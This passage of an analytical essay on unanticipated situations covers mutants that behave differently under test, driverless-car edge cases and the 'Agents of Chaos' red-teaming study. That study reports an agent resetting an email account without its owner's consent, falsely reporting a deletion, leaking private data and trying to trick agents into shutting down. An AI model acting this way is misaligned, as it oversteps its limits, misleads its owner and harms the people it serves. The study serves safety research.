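Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Charles Ofria, who was studying small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To exclude mutations that made copying faster, he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then rose anyway. Unlike the main environment, the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These mutants passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

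Ofria next varied the test inputs in the same way as those in the main environment. This helped, but mutants then evolved that performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time, at random, so some still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. His original design assumed that a program would behave the same way in the test as in normal operation, and left out a difference between the two that the evolved programs responded to.

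None of this shows how often simulators have such faults. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions from researchers whose simulations had behaved unexpectedly, and chose 32 stories for what they call a "greatest hits" collection.

### Driverless cars and the heavy tail

Driverless cars have to deal with places that nobody built for them. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, illustrates the difficulty with a mirror ball somewhere other than a dance floor (Tech Brew, 2026). The industry calls such situations edge cases. Each is rare, but in theory their variety has no limit.

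Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that this variety limits what testing can achieve. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. In each, a company tests its cars for a billion miles and fixes every kind of surprise it sees. The table shows some of the steps.

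| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen in testing | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

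Testing makes the car safe in the first world, but in the second the company fixes about 1,000 faults and the car is only 1 per cent better. Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail because the many rare kinds of fault together account for most of the risk.

The company could tell from its test log which world it was in. In the second world, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the Good–Turing estimate described earlier would give about a 99 per cent chance that the next surprise is of a new kind. In the first world, the estimate would be close to zero. This method works only while the cars keep driving in the same conditions.

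The argument shows what would follow from a heavy tail, but its figures are invented. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides. Real roads probably have some common surprises as well as many rare ones. If so, early repairs would help more than they do in the second world.

The arithmetic also assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own repair. A company that teaches its cars to recognise people in yellow raincoats may also improve their recognition of people in yellow jackets. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman himself expects that engineers can work out whole classes of unusual situation from what they see on the road. He doubts only that driving until the cars fail and then fixing each failure would be enough by itself.

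Testing on private tracks or in simulation is cheaper, or at least safer, than driving a billion miles on public roads. But Koopman points out in his slides that both methods test only what somebody has thought of. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, extend this criticism to industry safety standards, which emphasise hazards that engineers have identified and are based on the assumption that a person supervises the vehicle. A human driver can also deal with hazards that nobody identified, so a car without one needs another way to handle them.

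### Ordinary objects in unfamiliar combinations

Familiar objects can also surprise a system. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car's training will certainly have included people, poles and stop signs, but the correct response depends on whether the pole is fixed, which a model could easily leave out.

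Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers must have known about raincoats, but they had apparently not trained the system on rainy days or near construction sites, where such clothing is common.

Adding the missing examples does not always work. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried without success to help train the cars of Waymo, a driverless taxi company, to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is training a system to learn the whole task of driving at once, because it can be hard to find examples that correct an unwanted behavior. In that case the designers know about the feature but have difficulty getting the car to respond to it.

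However, Koopman goes too far when he defines every mistake not caused by an equipment defect as an edge case. This makes it trivially true that edge cases cause those mistakes. It also groups a car that has never encountered a hand-held stop sign with one that has encountered thousands of school buses and still drives past them.

### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle, and people had to swerve round them. Waymo suspended its service.

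Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and occasionally request a check to confirm that this is the safest choice. The company says its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark lights during the power cut, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failures.

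An unusual number of traffic lights failed at once that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock in the city mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights. The Reuters article *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reports that the company had set up its confirmation process early in its deployment and was adapting it to the current size of its fleet. This suggests that the process could not handle so many simultaneous requests from cars.

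An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a person takes one minute to answer each check, and a car normally requests one every ten hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars then has fewer than two checks in progress on average. In a power cut, each car might request one every ten minutes, which would require 100 people answering at once. If the company employs ten, cars will soon be waiting in the road. A fleet of 50 cars in the same power cut would need only five people, so the same design would have worked.

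The cause was therefore probably that the designers had accounted for the number of simultaneous requests but misjudged it. The cars' information also left out regional power cuts. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo is updating its fleet with this information so that cars can cross affected junctions more decisively. Before the update, a car could detect that a traffic light was out but had less information about whether the fault was local.

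Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman's point that computer drivers are not independent of one another. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at a dark junction, where people would react in different ways. Even if 98 per cent of 1,000 cars respond correctly, 20 are in trouble, possibly on streets that ambulances need. Koopman told Reuters that a similar failure after an earthquake would have been a real problem. He wants operators to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

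### Asking people for help

Waymo and its competitors use remote assistants, so they do not rely on a complete list of situations. A car can request help when its software has low confidence in what to do, and the assistant sees the scene through the car's sensors. Koopman considers this an admission by the industry that it cannot train cars for every edge case, but he does not object to remote assistance if companies do it safely.

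This works only if the car recognises that it needs help, and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and makes few mistakes. Recognising the need is difficult for the same reasons that make unawareness difficult. Koopman notes that learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they weren't trained on. The cars did request help during the power cut, but a car that mistook a worker's sign for a fixed one would have no reason to do so.

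Remote assistance also needs spare capacity for rare emergencies, which is expensive to maintain. A company could limit where and when its cars drive, but San Francisco's streets were within Waymo's operating area both before and after the lights failed.

None of these incidents shows that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. People also meet things they have never seen before and, as Koopman says, find a way to muddle through. A fair comparison would use crashes per mile on similar roads, and a fleet with an incomplete list could easily do better than people. But a low crash rate over several ordinary years would not show how the fleet would behave in an earthquake, and it would not include cars that block a junction without hitting anything.

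### Six agents and twenty researchers

Software agents can also meet people and situations their designers did not plan for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, stored memory and messaging services. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account and its own virtual machine, where it could run any command, and could talk to people on the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

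The setting was partly closed. The virtual machines were isolated and the chat servers were private, but the agents could send email to outsiders and post on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents.

In the first of the study's eleven main cases, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret. She was not Ash's owner, the person who had set it up and controlled it. Ash agreed but then revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, because its setup was incomplete. When she kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting its entire email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. After she approved this twice, Ash reset the account and reported that the secret was gone.

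The reset had removed only the email program's settings on Ash's machine. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, where Ash's owner could see it. Ash could not use email until he reinstalled the program.

Shapira and colleagues compare this with the frame problem because Ash failed to realise that its action would also affect its owner. The comparison better fits Ash's false report that the message had changed. The original frame problem was how to infer what an action leaves unchanged, and resetting the program on one machine left the message on the provider's server unchanged.

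It is less clear that Ash overlooked the damage to its owner. Ash had called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, which suggests that its model included how drastic the action was. But it asked the person who wanted the email deleted instead of the owner, who depended on the account. Ash either gave too little weight to the owner's interests or misjudged whose permission it needed.

The researchers who configured Ash had also left it without a tool for deleting a single email. Withholding a tool normally limits the harm an agent can do, but Ash could run any command, so it used a more destructive method instead.

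### What the agents failed to take into account

Several other failures concerned who was asking and who could read the answer. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in its owner's email but, when asked for the whole email, gave it out with the number included. Another researcher, who was not Ash's owner, obtained a list of 124 emails from Ash by claiming the matter was urgent. Ash also announced, in a Discord channel that other people could read, that it would reply "silently via email only".

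In another case, someone persuaded Ash to store a link to a "constitution" that people outside its owner's control could edit. The document included invented holidays with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the chat server because the document listed them as banned, and passed the link to another agent without being asked.

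Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a reliable model of whom they serve and who else their actions affect. They also distinguish failures that better engineering could probably fix from deeper ones. An agent's language model receives the owner's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email in the same stream of text, so it cannot determine with certainty which words carry authority.

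Language models have words for owners, strangers and public channels, whereas the doctor in the earlier example did not know about AIDS. The agents more often failed to apply what they could already represent, as in the relevance problem. Adding "who can read this channel" to a designer's list would help the designer write a test or a restriction, but it would not ensure that the agent considered who could read the channel.

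### The attacks that failed

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which expected failures did not occur. One agent refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents, even when the researcher encoded them, put them in an image or presented them as system commands. Another refused to send an email under a false sender's address. A third would not alter stored emails directly, although it was technically able to.

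In the fourth case, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rightly disbelieved the email, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that it had described as stolen. An impostor who had really taken over that account would have given them the same reassurance.

The fifth case was more encouraging. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another agent, Mira, agreed to the same request. Nobody had told the agents to discuss the researcher, but when Doug read Mira's summary of the day, it warned Mira that the requests resembled an attempt to probe their systems, and the two agreed to be more cautious.

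These cases do not provide a failure rate, because the participants were trying to break the agents, they did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and at least one attack worked only after several people had tried it and failed. Shapira and colleagues state that they aimed to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist. The agents were also early prototypes with unreliable scheduling and incomplete tools, and newer models may behave differently.

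The study did not run the same agents on the same tasks in a closed test, so it cannot show that open use caused the failures. A test with a Social Security number in a simulated mailbox could have revealed that an agent hands over whole emails too readily. A prepared test would more likely have missed the editable constitution, because a participant made it up during the study.

### The same system in two settings

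As Shapira and colleagues point out, one concrete example is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. Koopman's slides illustrate how much. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars have fewer than one critical mishap per 100 million miles. If the true rate were exactly one per 100 million, the cars would still have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without a critical mishap. Koopman suggests testing for three to ten times the target distance, which at the upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Published accounts will therefore contain many striking failures even if most systems usually work.

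Studies that observe one system in two settings avoid some of this bias, but their results are mixed. Thompson's circuit lost little when he moved it to another part of the chip. When Singh and colleagues changed the environment in their terminal experiments, however, their agents did much worse. One likely reason is that they chose the changes to defeat a known solution. OpenAI compared simulated and real conversations and found that predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally close to the real ones, with some large errors.

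Some evidence also comes from comparing narrower sandbox tests with broader ones, without any move to open use. Shapira and colleagues cite HAICosystem, a 2025 project that simulated longer exchanges between users, agents and tools. Such work has found that single-exchange tests can substantially underestimate risk, because harmful intentions may become apparent only over several turns.

None of these studies counted how many consequential features a model omitted before and after the system left its closed environment. To measure that for an agent like Ash, researchers would need to give it the same requests in a closed copy of its environment and in the live one, record how often it failed in each, and trace the additional failures in the live environment to their causes. Some would come from features that the copy lacked, such as the second copy of an email on a provider's server. Others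 might occur because more people were using the agent or because they were trying harder to make it fail.
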